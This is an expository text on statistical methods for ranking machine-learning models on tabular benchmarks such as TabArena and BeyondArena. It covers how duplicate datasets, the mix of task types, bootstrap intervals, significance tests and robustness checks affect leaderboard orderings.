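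Nash averaging, another proposal by Balduzzi and colleagues, deals directly with copies. It uses a game in which two players each choose a method, and a player's payoff is the log-odds that their method beats the other's. In equilibrium, each player mixes methods so that the opponent can't gain by changing their own choice. A method's Nash average is its mean log-odds of beating the methods in this mix. If there are several equilibria, the scheme uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

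In the earlier cycle, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of three datasets. Adding an exact copy of Z puts Y in the lead with a win rate of 56%, because Y usually beats both Z and the copy. X drops to 44% because it usually loses to both. Nash averaging keeps all the methods level, because Z and its copy share the third of the weight that Z had alone.

In the five-method example, A beats every rival on most datasets, so both players always choose A, and only results against A count:

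| Method | Matches won against A | Nash average |
|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 |
| B | 2 of 5 | −0.41 |
| C, D and E | 1 of 5 | −1.39 |

E2 would also get −1.39, and nothing else would change. But the scheme leaves out most of the data, so C, D and E tie even though C beats E on four of the five datasets.

Nash averaging protects against copies and against weak methods that no player would choose, but not against every new method. If a new method beat A on most datasets, the players might stop choosing A, and every score could change. Nash averaging therefore doesn't satisfy the independence premise either.

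### Counting a dataset twice

The choice of datasets matters too, and duplicates are the simplest case. The table shows which method comes first in the example if one dataset counts twice:

| Dataset counted twice | Average rank and Elo | Normalised score | Harmonic mean rank | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B | A |
| D1 or D2 | A | B | B | B |
| D3 | A | A | C | A |
| D4 | A | A | D | A |
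| D5 | A | A | A | A |

Average rank is stable here because A has a clear lead. Harmonic mean rank is the most sensitive because it gives first places so much weight. Counting D3 twice is enough to put C first, although C wins that dataset by only 0.01.

Near-duplicate datasets are not as easy to find as exact duplicates. Erickson and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks often used different versions of the same data, with the same name and source but different preprocessing, columns or even targets. Results on two such versions are not independent evidence about a method.

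Metrics can also duplicate each other. Rofin and colleagues compared seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness, using four measures of efficiency for each task: power use, running time, GPU use and estimated carbon emissions. All four largely reflect how much computation a model needs. With plain Borda counts, this overlap favoured small, fast models.

They then tried two remedies. The first, a weighted Borda count, gives each group of criteria a fixed total weight, however many criteria it contains. The second, a two-step version, ranks the models within each group and then combines the group rankings. DeBERTa ranked first on mean performance, DistilBERT on the weighted Borda count and ALBERT on the two-step version. Grouping removes the effect of repeated measures, but which model ranks first also depends on the grouping method.

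Balduzzi and colleagues describe a version of Nash averaging for datasets, in which one player chooses a method and the other a dataset. Copies of a dataset then share the weight that a single copy would get. This approach needs scores on a common scale. The dataset player prefers datasets on which even good methods score badly, so a dataset of pure noise could get a lot of weight.

### The mix of task types

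Regression accounts for 13 of TabArena's 51 datasets, so it has about a quarter of the weight in the overall ordering. If a scheme averages over datasets and the pool of methods stays the same, changing that share can reverse the order of two methods only if one is ahead on classification and the other on regression.

The types did disagree about the leader in 2025. RealMLP led TabM by 17 Elo points overall, but on the 38 classification datasets TabM was ahead by 22 points, according to Lennart Purucker's *New LBs*, a set of files for the TabArena website. TabM's average rank there was about 0.8 places better than RealMLP's. For RealMLP to lead overall, it must have been about five places better than TabM on an average regression dataset. With the same 38 classification datasets and about six regression datasets instead of 13, the two would have been roughly level. (The classification files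 include one extra entry, the AutoGluon system, but this hardly affects the estimate.)

The second place on BeyondArena is even closer. In the snapshot that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, Kumo-Tabular-Medium has an overall rating of 1378 and TabPFN-3.5 has 1377. Their average ranks show why:

| Entry | 98 classification datasets | 44 regression datasets | All 142 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular-Medium | 10.2 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
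| TabPFN-3.5 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

A slightly smaller share of regression datasets would have put TabPFN-3.5 second. Nothing about the two models makes 44 the right number.

Counting one match per split instead of one per dataset would also change the datasets' weights. The TabPFN-3 evaluation has 816 splits in total, so 17 small datasets must have 30 splits each and the other 34 must have 9 each. Those 17 would then have 63% of the weight instead of 33%.

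One way to avoid choosing a mix is to keep the problem types separate. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, treats TabArena's binary, multi-class and regression results as three separate benchmarks. This suits a reader who knows which type of problem they have, but each benchmark then has fewer datasets, with only eight for multi-class classification.

### Different tasks, different winners

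In 2021, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues called this problem a "benchmark lottery", in which a method can look superior partly because of the tasks a benchmark happens to include. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of 22 systems on SuperGLUE could win under some choice of task weights. A system won if it beat or tied every other system in a weighted pairwise majority vote. The language model T5, for example, wins if two question-answering tasks get half the weight each. With equal weights, no system beat all the others.

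Those weights are extreme, but restricting a benchmark to certain datasets is common and has the same effect. TabPFNv2 was 11th on TabArena's full leaderboard in June 2025 but first by a large margin on the 33 datasets within its size limits. The full leaderboard would have badly misled someone with a few thousand rows of data, and the restricted one would have done the same to someone with a hundred thousand.

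Earlier tabular benchmarks also made very different choices from TabArena's. Erickson and colleagues applied their selection criteria to them and found that few datasets qualified:

| Earlier benchmark | Datasets | Datasets that meet TabArena's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| TabRepo (Salinas and Erickson) | 200 | 19 |
| TabZilla (McElfresh and colleagues) | 196 | 13 |
| AMLB | 104 | 15 |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 47 | 12 |

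Their rankings may still be right for a collection that includes more small, old or artificial data. TabArena's criteria are also partly a matter of judgement, and Erickson and colleagues publish their notes on each dataset so that others can object.

TabArena and BeyondArena now disagree about some of the same models. The table gives the October 2026 results, with RealMLP tuned and ensembled and the two foundation models in default form:

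| Entry | TabArena Elo | TabArena improvability | BeyondArena Elo | BeyondArena improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1476 | 15.1% | 1225 | 15.5% |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1577 | 13.0% | 1176 | 16.6% |
| TabICLv2 | 1561 | 12.5% | 1170 | 16.0% |

RealMLP is behind both foundation models on TabArena and ahead of both on BeyondArena. The two leaderboards have different datasets and different pools of methods, with 99 entries on one and 41 on the other, so you can't tell from the Elo ratings alone which difference caused the reversal. The datasets are the more likely cause, because the order also reverses on improvability, which depends on the pool only through the best error on each dataset. BeyondArena includes time-ordered and grouped problems, and it has 27 datasets with more than 100,000 rows, compared with 2 on TabArena.

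## Whether a difference in the ordering is more than noise

In October 2026, Kumo-Tabular led LimiX-2 by 9 Elo points on TabArena. Even with the scheme, the pool and the mix of tasks fixed, chance alone could produce a lead that small. Both the random division of each dataset into training and test rows and the choice of datasets introduce chance.

### Noise from splits and noise from datasets

Repeating the split reduces the first kind of noise, which is why TabArena averages 9 or 30 splits per dataset. More splits don't reduce the second kind, because another 51 datasets would still give a somewhat different ordering. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) contrasts benchmarks with elections and sports championships, where the whole population takes part and counting the results is enough. A benchmark is only a sample, and its readers care about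 datasets outside it.

Suppose that one method's lead over another varies between datasets with variance τ², and that each split adds noise with variance σ². With N datasets and S splits of each, the variance of the average lead is

τ²/N + σ²/(N × S)

More splits shrink only the second term. Treating every split as a separate dataset instead gives (τ² + σ²)/(N × S), which goes to zero as S grows. If τ and σ are equal, the resulting interval around the lead is 2.2 times too narrow with 9 splits per dataset and 3.9 times too narrow with 30. Splits of the same data are also not independent. In three-fold cross-validation, for example, any two training sets share half their rows.

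In the five-method example, A beats B on three of the five datasets. Suppose each dataset has 30 splits, and its winner wins on all 30. If we count datasets, the 95% interval for A's chance of beating B on a new dataset runs from 15% to 95%. If we count the 150 splits instead, it runs from 52% to 68%, and A looks clearly better. But the extra results only confirm which method wins on each of D1 to D5, and don't show which would win on a sixth dataset.

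Large, Lines and Bagnall (2017), in *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)*, separate the two kinds of noise when they compare two classifiers on many datasets. They either count the datasets on which the classifiers differ significantly across the splits, or average each classifier's errors over the splits and compare the averages, one pair per dataset.

Counting matches as independent evidence causes a similar problem, because an entry with a bad result on a dataset loses many of its matches there at once. If every order of TabArena's original 44 entries were equally likely, the number of rivals that an entry beats on one dataset would have a standard deviation of 12.7. It would be only 3.3 if the entry's 43 matches were independent coin tosses.

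### The bootstrap over datasets

The bootstrap estimates how much an ordering would change with other datasets by redrawing the ones at hand:

1. Draw N datasets at random from the N in the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Recompute every method's score from the columns drawn.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each method, cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of its scores. The range that remains is its 95% interval.

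Suppose the first draw from the example gives D2, D2, D4, D1 and D5. B's average rank is then (1 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 5)/5 = 2.6, which puts it second behind A instead of level with D in third place. Over all possible draws, A comes first 84% of the time, B 9%, C 6%, and D and E about 1% each. B's 95% interval for average rank runs from 1.8 to 5.0. A's interval has no width because A is second on every dataset, so its average rank is always 2.0. A can still lose first place because the other methods' average ranks vary between draws.

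Cheng and colleagues list error margins for every entry in the October 2026 snapshot of TabArena:

| Entry | Elo rating | Margin above | Margin below | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 161 | 100 | 1858 to 2118 |
| LimiX-2 | 1948 | 128 | 83 | 1865 to 2076 |
| Kumo-Tabular-Medium | 1898 | 105 | 77 | 1821 to 2003 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 | 102 | 65 | 1794 to 1961 |
| TabFM | 1781 | 102 | 98 | 1683 to 1883 |
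| Causilo | 1780 | 81 | 49 | 1731 to 1861 |
| LightGBM (T+E) | 1411 | 27 | 26 | 1384 to 1437 |

The 9-point gap at the top is much smaller than these margins, and Kumo-Tabular's range includes the ratings of the next three entries. The margins are wide near the top because each further win there adds many rating points, and for the same reason they are wider above the rating than below it. TabFM and Causilo have almost the same rating, but TabFM's range is about 70 points wider. This fits TabFM's more uneven results, since a redraw of the datasets can easily include more or fewer of those it does well on.

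The first TabArena leaderboard had much narrower margins. RealMLP was rated 1569, with a margin of 26 points above and 27 below, although the benchmark had the same 51 datasets. Erickson and colleagues followed Chatbot Arena's procedure, where each match is a separate vote, with 100 bootstrap rounds. Treating TabArena's 48,246 matches as independent would give RealMLP a margin of just under 30 points, so the bootstrap probably resampled matches instead of datasets. If so, the published margins were too small. By October 2026, RealMLP's margin had grown to more than 40 points, even though it had more than twice as many opponents. With only 100 rounds, the ends of each interval are also uncertain, because each depends on the two or three most extreme draws.

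Adding datasets narrows the interval slowly. On BeyondArena, the interval for TabPFN-3.5 is 136 points wide on the 44 regression datasets and 75 points wide on all 142. The ratio of the widths is about 1.8, as is the square root of 142/44, so halving an interval takes about four times as many datasets.

The bootstrap assumes that the benchmark's datasets are a random sample of the problems a reader cares about. It can't detect that a benchmark has too few large tables, or that a model has seen some of the test data during pretraining.

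### Comparing two methods directly

The difference between two methods can be significant even when their intervals overlap. Suppose two ratings each have a margin of 50 points and vary independently. The intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds 100 points, but the margin for the gap is √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71 points. A gap of 80 points would therefore be significant despite the overlap.

Two methods' ratings on a benchmark do not vary independently, because each draw gives both methods the same datasets. The variance of the gap between the ratings is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The gap therefore varies less than the separate intervals suggest if both methods do well and badly on the same datasets, which makes the covariance positive, and more if they have opposite strengths, which makes it negative.

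The rating ranges of two methods can overlap even when one is significantly better than the other. TabAbax is rated 1676, with a range of 1618 to 1750, and TabPFN-3 is rated 1626, with a range of 1581 to 1687. But TabAbax has the lower error on 70% of TabArena's datasets, or about 36 of 51. The sign test treats each dataset as a coin toss. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur only about once in 200 times. With 51 datasets and no ties, a method needs at least 33 wins over a rival to be significantly better at the 5% level.

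The bootstrap can also test the difference between two methods directly, by computing the difference between their scores in each draw and taking the 95% interval of those differences. In the example, A's lead over B in average rank has an interval from −0.2 to 3.0, and B is ahead in 9% of draws. The ratings of Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 imply a record of about 26 wins to 25, which would give no evidence that either is better.

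### The Friedman test and the critical difference

Many papers report significance tests instead of intervals, and they usually begin with the Friedman test. It checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if all methods were equally good and every order on a dataset were equally likely. With M methods and N datasets, the statistic is

S = 12 / (N × M × (M + 1)) × [sum over methods of (rank total − N(M + 1)/2)²]

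A method's rank total is the sum of its ranks, and N(M + 1)/2 is what each total would be if all were equal. In the example the totals are 10 for A, 13 for C, 17 for B, 17 for D and 18 for E, and the expected total is 15. The squared differences add up to 46, so S = 12/150 × 46 = 3.68. For five methods, S must exceed 9.49 to be significant at the 5% level, so the Friedman test gives no evidence that the methods differ. Counting 30 splits per dataset as separate datasets would make S 30 times as large, about 110, and the same five datasets would seem to show a clear difference.

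A significant result means only that the methods are not all equal. One very weak baseline can be enough to produce it, so researchers follow it with a test for each pair. The traditional choice is the Nemenyi test, the test based on average ranks from the previous section. It declares two methods different if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference

CD = q × √(M(M + 1) / (6N))

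The factor q grows with the number of methods, and is 2.73 for five methods at the 5% level. In the example, the square root is 1, so the critical difference is 2.73 places. The largest gap, 1.6 places between A and E, is smaller than this.

If 15 more datasets repeated the same pattern of ranks, making 20 in total, the critical difference would fall to 1.36. A would then be significantly better than B, D and E, but not C. Benavoli and colleagues use a slightly stricter factor of 2.81 in an example of the same size, which gives a critical difference of just over 1.40. A's lead of 1.4 places over B and D would then narrowly miss significance.

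A critical difference diagram places the methods along a line by average rank and draws a bar over each group whose members do not differ significantly. For the 20 datasets with q = 2.73, one bar would join A and C, and another would join C, B, D and E. C is under both bars because the data can't separate it from A or from B, D and E.

Erickson and colleagues drew such diagrams for TabArena in 2025, using the tuned and ensembled entries where available. The top group always contained at least one neural network and one gradient-boosted tree model, which supports their view that neither family had won.

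The critical difference grows very large in a large pool. For the 99 entries of October 2026, the version that Benavoli and colleagues describe gives a critical difference of about 25 places. Kumo-Tabular, with an average rank of 6.2, would not differ significantly from any of the next 18 entries. The last of these, the default version of RealTabPFN-2.5, has an average rank of 30.5, and the ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular beats it on 93% of datasets. Benavoli and colleagues trace the problem to the test's assumption that all rank orders are equally likely. Researchers run the test only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption. The test's results also depend on which other methods are in the pool.

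### Pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction

By 2017, Large and colleagues had replaced the Nemenyi test with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each pair of classifiers, which uses only the two methods' own results. The test ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the two methods' errors, ignoring its sign, and adds up the ranks of the datasets each method won. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

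B beats A by 0.08 on D1 and D2, and A beats B by 0.10 on D3 and D4 and by 100 on D5. When the differences are ranked by size, B's ranks sum to 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and A's to 3.5 + 3.5 + 5 = 12. The p-value is 0.25, so the difference is not significant. No result on five datasets could be significant at the 0.05 level, because even if one method won all five, the p-value would be 2/32 = 0.0625.

The Wilcoxon test also has the problem of units, since the difference on D5 is the largest only because its errors are in dollars. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the scores on each dataset between those of the worst and best methods before testing. But the worst and best scores depend on which methods are included, so other methods can affect the comparison between two methods. The sign test has neither problem, but it ignores the size of differences and so often misses real ones.

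Testing many pairs makes false alarms more likely. At the 5% level, each test of two equally good methods has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and Wainer calculates that 100 independent tests have a 99.4% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests each p-value must be below 0.0005. With this stricter threshold, real differences can go undetected. TabAbax's win over TabPFN-3, with a p-value of about 0.005, would not be significant if the correction covered comparisons with all 98 rivals.

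Holm's correction is less strict. It sorts the k p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first p-value passes but the second fails, so 0.04 does not count as significant either, although it is below its own threshold.

Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues followed this procedure for 21 models on their 94 biomedical datasets. The Friedman test showed significant differences overall, but no two of the ten models with the best average ranks, which ran from 8.0 to 10.0, differed significantly. The order within the top ten is therefore unreliable, although the weakest models, such as a single decision tree, were significantly worse than the leaders.

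### Differences too small to matter

Those ten models may still differ in quality. Wainer points out that a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few datasets, while with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. A significance test therefore doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter.

Wainer's alternative is a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model, the model behind Elo ratings. It combines the observed wins with an initial assumption about which strengths are plausible, and produces a probability distribution over the methods' strengths rather than a single best-fitting strength for each. This distribution gives the probability that one method is better than another. One can also set a region of practical equivalence, for example a win probability between 45% and 55%, and calculate the probability that the true value lies inside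 it.

A simpler calculation for a single pair assumes that, before the test, every win probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If A then beats B on three of five datasets, there is a 56% chance that A's true win probability exceeds 55%, about a 25% chance that it is below 45%, and a 19% chance that it is in between, which would make the two practically equivalent. If Kumo-Tabular beat LimiX-2 on 26 of 51 datasets, the chance of practical equivalence would be only about 53%. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 400 datasets, even if each model won exactly half of them. TabArena is therefore too small to establish either which of its top two models is better or that they are equally good.

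Wainer also applies the idea within each dataset, as a "local" region of practical equivalence. A difference that is small relative to the variation between splits counts as a tie instead of a win. Suppose the difference between A and C varies between splits with a standard deviation of 0.04 on D1 to D4 and 40 on D5, and a difference must be at least 0.3 standard deviations to count as a win. A's leads of 0.02 on D1 and D2 are then wins, but the differences of 0.01 on D3 and D4 and of 10 on D5 are ties. With ties counting half, A's win rate against C falls from 80% to 70%.

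This removes one weakness of ranks and ordinary Elo ratings, which ignore the size of a lead, but it requires choosing an extra threshold. The model also counts wins between pairs, so if it treats the matches on a dataset as independent, its probabilities will be too confident for the reason given earlier. Because each method still has a single strength, the model can be misleading about specialists like B.

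### Ten leaderboards and three checks

A lead can be larger than noise and still be narrow or uneven. In *Position*, YongKyung Oh measured how often this happens among the top 20 models of ten public leaderboards (14 models on two of them). For each pair, the model with the better mean score is the winner, and its lead has to pass three checks:

- **Effect size.** The average lead, divided by the standard deviation of the lead across datasets, must exceed 0.2.
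- **Win rate.** The winner must do better on more than 60% of the datasets.
- **Removal.** Reversing the order must require removing more than 20% of the datasets.

In the example, with D5 in dollars, E has a lower mean error than A. E's lead averages 1.96 with a standard deviation of 4.49, so the effect size is 0.44 and E passes that check. But E wins on only one of the five datasets, and removing D5 reverses the order, so E fails the other two checks.

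The table shows the percentage of pairs that fail each check on six of the leaderboards. TSFM-Bench is a forecasting benchmark that Oh analysed once with absolute errors and once with squared errors.

| Leaderboard | Datasets | Effect size | Win rate | Removal | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| TabArena, binary | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TabArena, multi-class | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
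| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

The other four leaderboards lie between 42% and 54%. Squaring the errors raises the failure rate on the same forecasts, because it gives more influence to a few datasets with very large errors.

These results concern orderings by mean error, so they do not apply directly to TabArena's official ordering, which uses Elo. The regression row mostly reflects the problem of units, which can let a single dataset determine the difference between two means. When that happens, the effect size is close to 1/√N, which is 0.28 for 13 datasets. The average effect size for the regression pairs is also 0.28, and it hardly varies between them. Almost all pairs therefore pass the effect-size check because of the units problem, not because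 their leads are convincing. The win-rate column is more relevant to Elo, because it shows how often the method with the better mean wins barely more than half of the datasets, or fewer.

The checks also do not test for noise the way an interval does. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differ significantly by the Wilcoxon test, yet 39% fail at least one check, so at least 14% differ significantly and still fail a check. Oh found that the failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57, and concluded that adding tasks does not solve the problem. This is expected, because more datasets make the estimate of a win rate more precise without raising a true rate of 55% to 65%.

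Oh gives three replies to the possible objection that the checks are too strict. First, the thresholds are lenient compared with the 2021 recommendation by Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues that a method should win at least 75% of the time before anyone calls it better. Second, the checks detect different weaknesses, so the failures do not all come from one demanding rule. Third, the failure rates remain high with looser thresholds. On HELM MMLU, more than 30% of pairs failed at least one check, whichever single threshold Oh varied.

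The last reply is the weakest. Loosening one threshold leaves the other two in place, so the combined rate can't fall far. A fairer test would loosen all three together. Oh also writes that the rates stay above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient single threshold. That can't be right, because four of the ten are already below 50% with the standard thresholds. Across the ten leaderboards, about 52% of all pairs fail at least one check.
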